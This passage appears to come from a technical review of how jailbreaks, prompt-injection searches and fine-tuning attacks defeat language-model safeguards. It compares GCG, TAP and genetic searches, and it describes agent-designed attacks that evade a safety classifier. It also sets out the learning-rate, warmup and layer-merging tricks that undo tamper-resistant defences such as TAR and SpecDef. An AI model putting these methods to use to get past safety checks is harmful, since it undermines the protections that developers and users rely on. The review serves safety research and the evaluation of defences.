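Over 500 steps, the search runs the model 256,000 times. It uses the gradient only to choose candidates, and each run checks one of them, so a bad estimate wastes one run rather than misdirecting the search. Carlini, who worked on the paper, credits the attack's success to this checking and to using much more compute than earlier attempts.

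An older method, AutoPrompt, also checked its candidates, but at each step it tested swaps at only one position, chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step. They also tested GBDA and PEZ, which search through continuous variables. The table gives attack success rates.

| Aim | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output an exact harmful text | Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
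| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with a request, separate suffix for each | Vicuna-7B | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with new requests, one suffix for all | Vicuna-7B | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

The last row shows that GCG misses attacks too. A single suffix, optimised on 25 requests, made Llama-2 comply with 84% of 100 new ones. But when GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded only 56% of the time. If the two sets of requests were about equally hard, the separate searches missed a working suffix for at least a quarter of all requests, so the 56% reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance to attack.

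### Does the gradient do the work?

GCG's success might come from the gradient or from testing a quarter of a million candidates. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested these two explanations in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, using prompt injections against AI agents that have tools such as email and calendars. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and hopes the agent follows them. The researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random tokens and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

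On Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-based ones about 25%. When a task counted as broken if any of four separate searches succeeded, the rates were 67% and 50%. The researchers suggest that the landscape is so irregular that the local slope adds little to broad exploration.

This experiment covered one small model and two of the benchmark's four domains. In one of those domains, stating the malicious instruction without any optimised tokens worked about 25% of the time. The advantage of random proposals could therefore be due to chance, but the experiment would probably have shown a large advantage for the gradient if there were one.

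*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) replaces GCG's exact gradient with a rough one. A linear formula predicts the gradient from the model's activations, which avoids the backward pass through the network. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 49.4% of the time with the exact gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. The predicted gradient also produced roughly twice as many successful attacks per second.

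A random suffix succeeded only 5.9% and 8.1% of the time on the same two models. But this baseline draws one suffix without testing any alternatives, so the gap shows that searching helps but doesn't show how much of the help comes from the gradient. We would expect exact and predicted gradients to perform equally well if the search needs only a rough direction from the gradient, but also if it doesn't need the gradient at all.

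The best evidence for using gradients comes from *Claudini* (2026), which compared 33 attack methods on equal compute. The task was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. GCG, which uses gradients, reached an average loss of 4.4 over five models, while the four methods that the paper classes as gradient-free ended between 10.5 and 15.7. One of these four altered its best suffix at random and kept any change that lowered the loss. Hofer and colleagues had found that another, RAILS, matched gradient-based methods at jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). However, *Claudini* removed the parts of each method that were specific to jailbreaking, and warns that a method that does badly on this task may still be a good attack.

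The results may differ because good swaps are rarer on some tasks than on others. If 1 swap in 100 lowers the loss, a random batch of 256 contains at least one good swap 92% of the time, so using the gradient can't help much. If only 1 in 100,000 does, the chance falls to 0.3%, and a gradient that made good swaps 100 times as common among the candidates would raise it to 23%. Forcing a model to produce ten random tokens requires a very specific output, while an agent that already tends to follow stray instructions may need only a slight push. None of these papers tests this explanation directly, which would require running GCG with random proposals on both kinds of task.

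### Searching between the tokens

Another approach is to search outside the real tokens and return to them at the end. At each position, the attacker keeps a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gives the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Gradient descent can then adjust the mixture in small steps. However, a mixture of two tokens isn't text, and rounding it to the nearest token can undo the progress. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call this lost progress the projection gap.

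To fix this, Cakar and colleagues lower a temperature during the search, which gradually forces each mixture towards a single token, so little rounding is left at the end. They report that this is 33 times as fast as GCG and succeeds more often. Larger models resisted their attacks, but they had limited compute, so this is weak evidence that those models are robust.

Continuous searches can work on text, even though GBDA and PEZ failed in 2023. In *Claudini*'s comparison, those two methods had average losses of about 11, while a newer continuous method, ADC, reached 4.5, about the same as GCG.

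### Letting a language model make the proposals

An attacker can ask another language model to propose whole passages instead of tokens, then score the passages on the target and ask for improvements. Hofer and colleagues tested one such method, TAP, which keeps several lines of attempts going and drops the weakest. TAP needs only the target's answers, not its weights. With GPT-5 writing the proposals, it succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23% to 24% for GCG. A search for a single task took 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG.

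The quality of the proposals made a large difference. When the attacker had to find one injection that worked across many tasks, TAP's success rate was 45.2% with GPT-5 as the attacker and 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Coherent text is a tiny fraction of all token sequences, but instructions that a model will follow are presumably common within it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used similar searches to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, either on fixed lists of known attacks or against searches that hadn't been adapted to the defence. One of the new methods was a genetic search that kept the best prompts and used a language model to suggest variations. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks.

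| Kind of defence | Defence | Search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Genetic | Above 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Genetic | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Genetic | Above 90% |
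| | PIGuard | Genetic | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| | MELON | Genetic | 76%, or 95% knowing the defence |

Nasr and colleagues report a gradient search against only one defence, RPO, where it did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table therefore doesn't show that gradient search would have failed against the other eleven defences.

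They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time. Comparing hundreds of people with one algorithm is uneven, but the result is the reverse of what happened with images, where simple algorithms broke defences far more effectively than people could. As with gradient masking, the defences' designers first reported low attack success rates because they had tested against weak attacks.

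### AI agents that design the search

In the *Claudini* experiments, AI agents wrote new search algorithms instead of attack text. Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of the 33 existing methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new method, ran it on a fixed compute budget and read the results. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps the edits that score better.

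Claude's best method on the random-token task was a continuous search built on ADC. Its average loss on new targets was 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best existing method after automatic tuning. On Llama-2-7B, however, its loss was 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05.

The researchers then used the agents' methods to attack a 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. They tried to make it output one chosen word. The agents had never worked on this model or task, but their best methods succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. In a separate experiment, agents designed attacks on an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety. Their best method got 80% of 40 new harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

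The agents mostly combined and tuned known techniques. Their few new ideas were largely ways to escape local minima, such as replacing some tokens at random when the search stops improving. For a search that changes one token at a time, a local minimum is any suffix that no single swap improves. These methods helped, so the searches seem to get stuck in local minima, unlike most training runs of large networks.

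The random-token task can also be solved with a suffix that contains an instruction to repeat the target, since the suffix is longer than the target. None of the 33 methods found this solution. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5, one of the other agents tested, found that it could start the search from a suffix that already contained the target, and it reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets. Claude's best method reached 0.26 on the same model. The researchers excluded GPT-5.5's shortcut because they wanted better search algorithms, but it shows that a general search can miss a good solution that someone who understands the problem would find immediately.

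### Attacks on frontier models

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a model whose weights are private, so they optimise a suffix on an open model and hope it transfers to the private one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and another open model. These suffixes made GPT-3.5 comply with 86.6% of harmful requests, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%, counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Optimising for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the suffixes became too specific to the models they were optimised on.

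Attacks transferred much less well in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. They succeeded up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

TAP could attack GPT-5 directly because it needs only the model's answers. Its average success rate was just under 5%, but the version that searched for a single injection to work across many tasks broke 30% of them in at least one of four separate searches. GPT-5 was therefore much harder to attack than the small open models, but still vulnerable. The failed transfers don't show whether a gradient search on GPT-5 itself would succeed, and testing that would require its weights.

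## Can a model be made to resist fine-tuning?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer of a private model can also filter requests and answers, but a safeguard for published weights has to be part of the weights. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusals, so researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are changes to the weights meant to survive fine-tuning.

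An attacker with enough money could train a harmful model from scratch, so no safeguard can make one impossible to obtain. Defenders instead try to make it expensive to retrain the published weights for a harmful use. They choose the point in weight space where the attacker's search starts, and they look for one where the model is useful but harmful solutions are slow to reach. This is difficult because weights that perform well on a new task usually lie close to the original weights.

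### RepNoise and TAR

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RepNoise, which disrupts how a model represents harmful content. It trains the model to keep its loss low on harmless text and high on harmful text. It also pushes the activations that harmful text produces in each layer towards random noise. The noise is needed because raising the loss alone can leave the information needed to produce harmful text in the inner layers, and fine-tuning then only has to reconnect it to the output.

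Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful questions with answers, at three learning rates, raised the harmfulness of its answers from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the RepNoise defence, harmfulness rose only to 0.12 or 0.13. Without its noise term, the defence failed, and harmfulness reached 0.70 to 0.77.

TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacks change the weights instead of the input. It first pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

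1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At several points along that run, compute the gradient of a loss that is low when the copy is still bad at predicting the text.
3. Apply those gradients to the original model, together with a gradient that preserves its other abilities.

The result depended heavily on the loss used in the second step. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high prediction error, the model learned to make the attacker's loss jump at the first step, but the loss soon came back down. Rewarding entropy, which is highest when the attacked copy assigns every token the same probability, worked better. It kept the attacker's loss high and nearly flat throughout the simulated run.

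"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests a defence called TAR on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to dangerous knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. Guessing would score 25%. Averaged across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% after the attack, while models with four other defences scored 61% to 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

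### Small changes to the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the published RepNoise and TAR models again. They mostly kept the original attacks but changed details that an attacker controls.

The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run left the model about as harmful as an attacked model without the defence. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Two of these had reportedly failed completely, and the third had raised biology accuracy to about 45%. The best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three. As with image classifiers, a defence that usually holds offers little protection, because an attacker can try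 again.

Both defences failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of the original code. For TAR, they also lengthened the learning-rate warmup from 30 steps to 100 and gradually lowered the rate afterwards instead of keeping it constant. With these changes and the same peak learning rate, the attack reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

**Training data.** Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text it was supposed to remember, rather than forget, largely restored its biology accuracy. Text that doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge can't teach it, so these results are strong evidence that neither defence had removed that knowledge.

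The first version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, the protected model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that their training data was contaminated. Their corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both versions solved fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

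The training curves suggest why warmup mattered. In the original attacks on TAR, the gradients were enormous for the first few steps and the loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that these oversized steps damaged the model, which would make the attack fail. With a 100-step warmup, the first step was about 1% of full size, and the loss fell smoothly. Developers use warmup in pretraining for a similar reason, since the landscape can be very sharp at the start. TAR seems to have made the landscape rough around the starting weights, but fine-tuning could still reach the weights an attacker wants.

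### Old mistakes and the authors' reply

Carlini, who worked on the re-evaluation, told Cognitive Revolution that both defences repeated known mistakes from image classification. One mistake was to rely on rough gradients, a form of gradient masking. He called this "literally the exact same argument" that designers of image defences had made in 2017, and said it failed in the same way once the attacker adjusted the learning rate, restarted the search and added warmup. The other mistake, in TAR, was to train against a weak attacker.

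TAR seems to protect best against attacks that resemble the ones it trained on. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations stalled a later 1,000-step attack for longer. Adding one previously successful type of attack to the training cut the accuracy that attack could recover from 58.7% to 29.7%. These results support Carlini's broader point in comparing TAR to early image defences that trained on FGSM, a one-step attack. His claim that TAR also trained against one-step attacks doesn't match the published method, which simulates 64 steps.

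Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the data mattered and traced part of the problem to a software bug. The training library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks reused data orders from TAR's training. Qi and colleagues quote the original claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps. In the updated paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds of steps, and report that the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in all five orders tested before becoming more variable. They also acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around the safeguard, and present it as a way to increase the resources attackers need at the start.

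Even the figure of 500 steps now looks too high. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned a TAR model at five learning rates. At the lowest, it reached 30.7% on the biology questions after 510 steps. At the two highest, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. A claim about how many steps a model can resist therefore means little unless the model was tested across a range of learning rates.

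### Slowing the search with curvature

The 2026 paper shares its first author with RepNoise, but it reports that RepNoise and every other earlier defence it tested fail against ordinary fine-tuning when the attacker varies the learning rate. It then describes three ways a defender could try to slow gradient descent. The first is to start the attacker in a bad local minimum, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find deliberately. The second is to start the attacker far from any harmful solution, but pretrained weights are already close to solutions for many tasks. The third is to increase the curvature, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

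A defender can make a model resist fine-tuning without changing what it computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is a² + b² = 2, so gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 1. If the defender changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the product is still 1, but the sharpness rises to about a million and the limit on the learning rate falls to 0.000002. At that learning rate, another weight with a curvature of 1 would need about 350,000 steps to get halfway to its minimum.

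*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) proves a related result for matrix factorisation. Multiplying one of the two matrices by a and dividing the other by a leaves their product unchanged, but the condition number (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest) grows as a⁴, which is 100 million when a is 100. The larger condition number slows gradient descent for the same reason.

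SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest factors by 10,000 in each of five layers, then inserts extra layers that undo the added stretching, so the model's answers hardly change. But the extra layers receive the stretched input, so if fine-tuning changes one of their entries by 0.00001, the effect can be as large as that of a 0.1 change in an ordinary layer. This can destabilise training even with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size.

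With SpecDef applied to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuning broke down after about ten steps at all five learning rates tested. Three optimisers designed to account for curvature or geometry also failed. However, SpecDef prevents harmless fine-tuning too, which removes much of the reason for publishing weights.

An informed attacker can also reverse the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that the attacker can spread the stretching over several added layers. A factor of a billion spread over four layers is only about 178 per layer. When they defended a single layer, adding three layers let fine-tuning pass 60% in 30 steps. When they protected every layer of a small model with a factor of 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many weights, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An attacker might also defeat SpecDef more simply, by merging its extra layers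 back into their neighbours.

The proof by Rosati and colleagues covers any method that raises curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs, under fairly standard assumptions about the network. They conclude that such methods can't provide security against a capable attacker. The methods may still stop people from removing safety training by accident.

### Removing what the search would find

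Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to rescue harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

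O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit-breaking, which redirects activations but leaves the knowledge in the weights.

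Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result for the strongly filtered model. The table gives the average number of fine-tuning steps before each model passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
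| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not within 510 steps | 126 steps |

Filtering was still the most durable of these, but 126 steps is far short of 10,000. The two experiments may have used different training text, and they measured knowledge differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of the quick gain in the table may therefore come from learning to guess from the options. Even so, the 126-step result is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

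Filtering can't stop an attacker from supplying the missing information. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens added only about 0.06% to the models' training, and a longer run on better material might teach them more. It's easier to put the information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered biology questions well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. They also tried training on false biology documents, which didn't clearly improve on filtering.

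### Testing cost and testing removal

If a defence only makes the harmful solution harder to find, the solution still exists, and testers should measure how much compute the most efficient successful attack needs. They therefore have to vary the learning rate, schedule, random seed and fine-tuning method, and design attacks based on how the defence works. They should also report the worst result. The first TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, although LoRA largely broke the defence. If two attacks restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be 31%, which would make the defence look effective.

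Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim of tamper resistance to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Claims about models are rarely that easy to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) finds that papers on tamper resistance use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

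A claim to have removed knowledge needs a different test. Testers can first fine-tune the model on unrelated data, where any large recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. They can then fine-tune both the defended model and one that never saw relevant material in pretraining on the same relevant examples. If the defended model learns much faster, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

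Tests of both kinds of defence should include attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations with much less effort, and without changing any weights. If a defence leaves the knowledge in the model, these methods could expose it however hard the model is to fine-tune. For a filtered model, the corresponding test is to put the missing information in the prompt.
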